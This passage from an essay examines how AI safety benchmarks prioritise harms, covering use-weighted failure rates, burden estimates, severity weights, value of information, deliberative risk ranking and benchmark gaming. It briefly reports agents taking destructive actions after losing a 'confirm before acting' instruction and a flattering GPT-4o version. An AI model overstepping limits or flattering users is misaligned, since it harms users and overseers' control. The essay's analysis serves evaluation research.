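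The makers later rebuilt the benchmark and renamed it ANIMA. *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark (ANIMA)* describes it as one of only two public benchmarks for bias against animals. The UK AI Security Institute's *ANIMA* page now offers it as a ready-to-run test. The institute's collection also includes *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?*, which tests whether models consider animals while doing an unrelated task. Developers can now run these tests much more easily, but they still have to care about the results.

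### Do tests follow attention?

Researchers may mostly test for harms that people already worry about. Only nine of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues catalogued appeared before 2021. Researchers published 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made language models famous. More than half of the datasets from 2018 to 2021 concerned social bias, which researchers had already found in older language technology. Prandi and colleagues call today's tests "reactive to past failures".

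This account explains well where new tests come from, but not why old ones stay in use. In July 2024, the five open datasets that developers used most in release reports dated from 2020 and 2022, even though more than two thirds of the catalogue was newer. Two of the five require a model to complete a piece of text, a format that suited older models better than chatbots. Developers may keep using old tests so they can compare new models with earlier ones. If so, a test can keep attention on a harm after the concern that prompted it has faded.

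Harms that get attention don't always get tested, either. An agent working on a long task may run out of room for its notes and summarise them, losing an instruction such as "confirm before acting". According to Li and colleagues, agents have taken destructive actions in real incidents of this kind, but none of the 40 benchmarks covers the problem.

The two accounts are compatible, since a scandal or a new product often prompts a test, and the test can then keep developers working on the harm. OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance seem to follow this pattern.

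The claim that testing for one harm takes effort away from others is the weakest part of the argument. It is plausible, since developers have limited time, but none of the evidence here measures how they divide that time. The experiment by Del Pinal and colleagues even suggests that work on one harm can help with another. A better study would follow two harms that worry people equally, introduce a test for one, and measure whether developers then did less about the other.

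### Courts, moderators and incident reports

Developers and governments can also learn about harms without a benchmark. Moderators see what people do with a product, victims sue, and journalists report what went wrong. For example, in May 2025, after several years of public cases involving sexual deepfakes, the United States passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove sexual images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request.

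These channels have gaps too. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the severity of incidents from a public database in 13 harm categories. Ten come from an earlier taxonomy, and the tracker adds psychological harm, damage to people's knowledge, and child sexual exploitation. People submit the incidents voluntarily, so harms that reporters find interesting are probably overrepresented. The tracker also can't capture harm that builds up across many events, such as job losses.

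Lawsuits leave out other harms. The actor in the false arrest story and the parents in California could sue, but a pig can't. Someone who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot may never see it as an injury.

All of these channels also work mainly after the harm has happened, which is too late for a biological attack.

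## Ways to set priorities openly

If tests steer attention, the people who make them should be able to explain why they chose some harms over others. They can base the choice on how often people make each kind of request, how much harm a failure would do, or whether a result would change anyone's decision. They can also ask a group of people to study the harms and rank them. With any of these methods, critics can identify the underlying judgements, dispute them, and see how changing one would affect the priorities.

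### Counting what people ask for

To weight a test by use, testers measure how often a system fails in each category and multiply that rate by the category's share of real requests. Yu and colleagues did this for 20 language models from 2023 and 2024. They took the failure rates from AIR-Bench 2024 and the shares from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries. Here are their figures for two of the models, Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic and the 8B version of Meta's Llama 3, with the resulting number of failures in a million queries:

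| Category | Share of queries | Opus failure rate | Llama failure rate | Opus failures per million | Llama failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 2.2% | 10.0% | 10 | 50 |
| Hate | 0.14% | 9.0% | 17.8% | 130 | 250 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 17.2% | 20.7% | 1,360 | 1,640 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 31.2% | 19.8% | 18,500 | 11,740 |
| All four | | 14.9% (average) | 17.1% (average) | 20,000 | 13,680 |

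Opus fails less often in three of the four categories and has a lower average failure rate, so it looks safer on the benchmark. Weighting the failure rates by use makes Llama look safer, but only because it fails less often on sexual content. Llama's 40 extra failures on self-harm barely affect the total, even if one of them leads to a death.

This method helps a company estimate which failures its users will encounter most often. Its main weakness is that it ignores severity, but the frequencies are also uncertain. Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat is not a representative sample, and a homework site and a companion app would get very different requests. The failure rates come from prompts that benchmark makers wrote to be harmful, while many real requests in the same category may be milder. Multiplying frequency by failure rate assumes that a model handles benchmark prompts and real requests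 equally well.

A sample can also miss rare requests. If none of a million sampled queries asked about nerve gas, the category would get a weight of zero, but the true rate could still be as high as three per million. On a service that handles a billion queries a day, that would mean 3,000 such requests daily.

### A burden 14 times as large

Testers can bring in severity by estimating expected harm, which is the harm that failures would do on average, given how often they happen and how bad they are. Yu and colleagues tried this in their trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. The prompts included open and indirect disclosures of a problem, role-play, and conversations in which the danger emerged gradually. The researchers then estimated each chatbot's "burden" by multiplying six quantities:

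| Quantity | Where the figure comes from | What could be wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers who ask AI for mental health advice | An estimate of 5.4 million | Some may have asked only once |
| Conversations per month | An assumption | Nobody observed the real number |
| Each chatbot's share | Estimates of how many teenagers it reaches | Its users may be more or less likely than others to ask for this kind of help |
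| Share of conversations about each problem | A national survey of how common the problems are | Teenagers may hide some problems from a chatbot, or discuss them more than others |
| Severity | A clinical scale, with weights from experts | Other experts might choose different weights |
| How far the answers fall short | A language model's ratings of five counselling skills | It matched an expert exactly on only 77% of 30 answers |

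In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good answer 12.5% of the time. But the researchers estimated that the burden from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as large.

Most of that gap comes from the number of users. The researchers put ChatGPT's reach at 59% and Claude's at 3%, which alone would make ChatGPT's burden nearly 20 times as large. The estimate was only 14 times, so GPT-5.6 Sol must have had a burden about 30% lower per conversation. A parent who chose a chatbot by total burden would therefore pick the one that did worse per conversation. The total is more useful to a regulator deciding which company to inspect first, or to OpenAI deciding how much to spend on a fix.

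The assumptions also affect some conclusions more than others. If teenagers have half as many of these conversations as the researchers assumed, both burdens fall by half and the ratio between them stays at 14. But the researchers also estimate that ChatGPT gives about 100,000 inadequate answers a month in conversations about self-injury without suicidal intent, and that number would fall by half too. They describe their results as possible exposure and don't claim to have measured clinical harm.

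### Three tiers of severity

Evaluators who lack usage figures can sort harms into a few tiers and give each tier a weight. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) does this for bias in nine uses of language models, tested with 12 datasets. Each dataset has a weight of 3 if it covers a "severe" use (medical, legal, hiring or mental health), 2 for a "moderate" use (education, recommendations or translation) and 1 for a "mild" use (news summaries or general chatbots).

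The researchers explain that they chose each use's tier by considering whether people can undo the harm, how vulnerable the people affected are, and how quickly the harm follows. They also acknowledge that the setting matters, so translating instructions for a hospital patient would be severe. But they give less reason for the 3:2:1 ratio. They say it reflects the relative size of the consequences but don't estimate that size, and a wrongful prison sentence is surely more than three times as bad as a slanted news summary.

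The weights matter only if changing them would change somebody's choice of model. Mekky and colleagues report that harm weighting changed the ranking substantially, but the unweighted totals they give don't match the averages of their individual scores. These are the totals for the five highest-scoring models, recalculated from the individual scores. A higher total means a fairer model.

| Weights (severe : moderate : mild) | Claude 4 | o4-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1 |
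|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 60.9 | 55.5 | 56.6 | 52.7 | 48.6 |
| 3 : 2 : 1 | 60.5 | 58.6 | 58.0 | 52.0 | 47.6 |
| 6 : 2 : 1 | 60.1 | 60.9 | 58.4 | 51.2 | 45.9 |
| 100 : 10 : 1 | 59.7 | 63.5 | 59.0 | 50.2 | 44.2 |

Going from equal weights to 3:2:1 swaps only two pairs of neighbours in the ranking of all eight models. Raising the weight on severe harms to 6 puts o4-mini ahead of Claude 4, and the two tie at a weight of about 4.7. DeepSeek-V3 comes fourth every time. Someone choosing between Claude 4 and o4-mini therefore has to decide how much worse the severe harms are, which isn't necessary when choosing between DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 4.

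### Rare disasters

A team that has to compare very different risks, such as epidemics and false news, can score each risk as a whole. It multiplies the probability of the harm by its severity, then by how far existing tests fall short, which is 10 minus a coverage score from 0 to 10. The risk with the highest result gets the next benchmark. An imaginary team might produce these scores:

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Coverage | Need for a new test |
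|---|---|---|---|---|
| False celebrity stories | 100% | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Slow erosion of trust | 50% | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Epidemic started with a model's help | 1% | 1,000 | 7 | 30 |
| The same epidemic, if less likely | 0.01% | 1,000 | 7 | 0.3 |

Erosion of trust ranks first partly because nobody has a test for it, but that test may be missing because nobody knows how to build one. The team should also consider how likely a new test is to work.

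The epidemic is harder to rank because no one has the data to tell a probability of 1% from one of 0.01%. At 1% it needs a new test more than celebrity stories do, and at 0.01% it needs one much less. If the team also raised the severity to a million, because an epidemic might kill most of humanity, the epidemic would score 300 even at 0.01% and come first. Expected harm is therefore a poor guide to rare disasters, because guesses that nobody can check can move them from the top of the ranking to near the bottom.

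Scoring only a typical case of each risk avoids some of these arguments, but it can badly understate the average. For example, Yu and colleagues roughly estimated that copyright lawsuits might cost a medium-sized chatbot service about $10,000 a year. They multiplied a model's failure rate by the number of relevant requests, the chance of a lawsuit and a typical court award of about $32,000.

That award is typical on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a tenfold increase. Awards in the 202 cases ranged from hundreds of dollars to millions. If awards follow a bell curve on that scale, the ordinary average is about $400,000, because a few enormous awards pull it up. Using that average, the same calculation would give well over $100,000 a year. Researchers can average 202 awards for copyright, but they have no comparable data for epidemics started with a model's help.

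Evaluators can also look at a system's worst answers instead of its average. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) had three language models judge how 11 models, including two of the judges, answered 901 socially sensitive prompts. For each model, they averaged the harm scores of the worst 5% of its answers (about 45). They argue that ordinary averages hide large differences in these worst cases. But the two measures rank the 11 models in the same order except for one adjacent pair. Looking at the worst answers also can't reveal a disaster that none of the prompts touch on.

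A better approach is to leave catastrophic harms out of the expected-harm calculation. A team can set a separate limit for each of them, as AI companies do in their frameworks for extreme risks, and use expected harm to divide the rest of its effort. The team still has to decide which harms are catastrophic, but it doesn't have to guess whether their probability is 1% or 0.01%.

### Would the result change a decision?

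Testing for a severe and fairly likely harm can be a poor use of money if everybody would do the same thing whatever the result. Decision theorists call the expected benefit of being able to act on a result the value of information. A test for a milder harm can have a higher value of information if its result could change what people do.

Suppose a company can install a filter that completely prevents a harm. It also has a test that catches 90% of the models with a problem and never raises a false alarm. The harms and costs here are in thousands of dollars:

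| | Nerve gas | False celebrity stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model has the problem | 20% | 50% |
| Harm if it does and there is no filter | 10,000 | 100 |
| Cost of the filter | 50 | 20 |
| Expected harm without a filter, before testing | 2,000 | 50 |
| Expected harm without a filter, after passing the test | 244 | 9 |
| Value of the test | 0 | 6 |

Without any tests, the company should install both filters, because each costs less than the harm it would prevent. If the model passes the nerve gas test, there is still a 2.4% chance the test missed a problem. That leaves an expected harm of 244, so the company should still install the filter, just as it would have without the test.

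If the model passes the celebrity test, the remaining expected harm is 9, less than the filter's cost of 20, so the company can skip the filter. Installing it only when the model fails lowers the average total cost from 20 to 14. The company should therefore be willing to pay up to 6 for the celebrity test and nothing for the nerve gas test, although nerve gas is a hundred times as harmful.

Companies may still have reason to test for nerve gas. The example assumes that the filter works, and checking that may be very valuable. A more sensitive test would also help. If it caught more than about 98% of the models with a problem, the company could do without the filter when its model passed.

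The argument is also easy to abuse. A company that has already decided to release its model could say that no result would change its mind, so no test is worth running. Testers should instead ask whether the result would change what a responsible company would do. They should also count decisions that the result might lead other people to make, such as a customer's decision to buy another system or a regulator's decision to intervene.

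### Asking people to rank the risks

The US Environmental Protection Agency faced a similar problem in the 1980s. It had more legal duties than it could carry out, and each group that lobbied it cared about one problem. Morgenstern, who directed the agency's Office of Policy Analysis, describes in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987) how the agency compared 31 problems, from pesticides on food to global warming.

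About 75 of the agency's managers and experts spent nine months on the comparison. They worked in four groups, one each for cancer, other health risks, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as haze and damaged materials. Each group ranked the problems separately, and the agency didn't combine the four rankings or decide which kind of risk mattered most. The experts had hoped to rely mainly on data but often had to use their judgement. For example, they had reasonably good figures for about 30 hazardous air pollutants but almost none for hundreds of others. They didn't know whether those 30 were the worst or only the ones somebody had studied.

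No problem ranked high in all four groups or low in all four. The agency put little effort into some problems that posed relatively high risks, including indoor radon and global warming, and a lot into hazardous waste sites, which posed medium or low risks. Overall, the agency's priorities matched opinion polls better than they matched its experts' estimates.

Morgenstern didn't conclude that the agency should simply follow the new rankings. Some risks, such as water pollution from factories, looked low because the agency had worked hard on them. The experts had also left out whether each risk could be reduced and how much that would cost. Advocates of cost-benefit analysis later used EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), the report on the project, to argue that all environmental protections should have to pass such an analysis.

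Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a more systematic method, which Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, set out. In one version, it works like this:

1. Experts define the risks and choose the attributes that matter, such as deaths per year and the most deaths in a single event.
2. They describe every risk on a summary sheet with the same format.
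3. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the risks alone.
4. Participants rank the attributes by importance. The organisers calculate the ranking of risks that this implies, and participants consider why it differs from their own.
5. The group discusses the risks and agrees on a ranking.
6. Each participant makes a final ranking in private and is free to disagree with the group.

In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) tested the method by having 218 risk managers rank health and safety risks at an imaginary middle school. The managers' overall rankings were reasonably consistent with those calculated from the risks' attributes, which suggests that they weren't ranking at random. Agreement also increased during the sessions, with the average correlation between two managers' rankings rising from 0.59 to 0.86.

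Members of the public can use the method too. In 2012, 26 Americans spent five or six hours each ranking ten threats to the country. They put pandemic flu first and cyberattacks last. They disagreed most about a nuclear attack by terrorists, which one group ranked first and another sixth, largely because they couldn't agree on how likely it was. Discussion can bring out what people value, but it can't settle how likely a threat is when nobody knows. Still, *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* compared rankings from this method with a national survey and found that the deliberative rankings were better informed and showed less evidence of bias.

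Makers of safety benchmarks could do the same. Organisers usually include no more than 14 risks, because longer lists confuse people, so AILuminate's 12 categories would fit. Paying 26 people $100 each, as the 2012 organisers did, would cost $2,600. The summary sheets would cost much more. The 2012 organisers drew on more than 400 reports to write theirs, and researchers know far less about how often chatbots harm people than about how often hurricanes do.

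The result would also be only a ranking, and *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* notes that a ranking alone doesn't show how large the risks are. A benchmark maker who wanted weights would have to ask participants how much worse each harm is than the next.

Public red-teaming events, where volunteers try to make a chatbot misbehave, are a partial parallel. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three of these events. They found that the events taught people how these systems fail, but the public could only evaluate systems that companies had already built. Who gets to define a chatbot's problematic behaviour is still disputed.

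Volunteers at red-teaming events look for failures but don't decide which harms matter most, as participants in a deliberative session do. They also base their views on whatever they happen to find, without a common set of facts about each harm. Organisers could combine the two approaches by ending a red-teaming event with a session in which volunteers rank the failures they found.

### What to publish

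Whichever method a team uses, readers need to know what it left out and why. An imaginary team with 1,000 prompts might publish a table like this:

| Harm left out | Reason | How bad the team thinks it is | What the team suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making poison gas | No chemist to grade the answers | Worse than anything it tested | Don't treat a good score as evidence about chemical weapons |
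| Social bias | Another benchmark covers it | Serious | Read both results together |
| Emotional dependence | It develops over months | Serious, but uncertain | Follow real users over time |
| Fake restaurant reviews | Too mild to spend prompts on | Mild | Nothing for now |

The column on severity gives readers the team's stated ranking, which they couldn't work out from the prompt counts.

The team should also publish the failure rate for each category, with the number of prompts and a margin of error, so that readers can apply their own weights.

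Most readers won't do that arithmetic, so the team should test how sensitive its conclusions are to the weights. It could report the point at which the answer changes. In the earlier example of Models A and B, it could write, "Model A looks safer if you give illegal activity more than 70% of the weight." For HALF, it could write that Claude 4 ranks first unless a severe dataset counts more than about 4.7 times as much as a mild one, with moderate datasets kept at a weight of 2. If one system does better in every category, the team can say that the weights don't matter.

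Finally, the team should set aside part of its budget, perhaps 10%, for harms that aren't on its list. It could pay people from different backgrounds to use the system freely and report anything that worries them. Yu and colleagues also suggest programs that generate new variations on test prompts, and websites where outsiders can submit problems. These findings don't belong in the overall score, because different people will try different things on each system. But the team could commit in advance to investigate every serious report and add a category when the same problem keeps coming up. OpenAI's expert testers sensed something was wrong with the flattering version of GPT-4o, and this rule would have obliged the company to investigate.

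### Cost, gaming and false precision

Small teams may struggle to do all this because some of it takes a lot of work. Yu and colleagues offer a 37-item checklist for benchmark makers and rate the effort each item takes. They give their highest effort rating to tracking how people actually use AI and to involving the communities a harm affects. They also worry that such demands could widen the gap between rich and poor research groups.

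But they rate both documenting the excluded risks and stating whose values define harm as low effort. A team that has just argued about what to leave out can write down its reasons in an afternoon. Even so, Yu and colleagues found that AIR-Bench 2024, which they praise for its broad coverage, fully met only seven of the checklist's 37 items and only partly met the one on documenting exclusions.

Another objection is that openness makes a test easier to game. If developers know the categories and weights, they can work on the most heavily weighted category and neglect the rest. This can be fine if the weights reflect how much harm each failure does, because the worst harms should get the most work. It becomes a problem when developers train on the test itself, so that the score improves while the system stays just as dangerous.

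*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead people, along with 196 remedies. One danger is that developers rerun a test until the score looks good. AILuminate's makers restrict how often developers can run it, and they keep its automatic judge secret. A team that takes these precautions also needs to keep its prompts private, but it can still publish its categories, weights and reasons.

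Benchmark makers can also choose weights to favour a particular system. Someone who wanted o4-mini to rank first in HALF could choose weights of 6:2:1 after seeing the results and present them as a judgement about severity. Teams should therefore publish their weights before they test any systems, and explain any later change.

The most serious objection is false precision. "14 times the burden" sounds like a measurement, although several of the numbers behind it are guesses. Decision-makers may remember the figure without its caveats, and a company could use an official-looking number to justify a decision it had already made.

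Leaving the numbers out doesn't solve this, because a benchmark with equal prompt counts also has exact weights, and nobody claims to have estimated them. A published guess is better because people can criticise it. But teams should give a range instead of a single figure, and say which input affects the result most. When the range is so wide that a harm could rank first or last, as with the epidemic, they should leave that harm out of the total.
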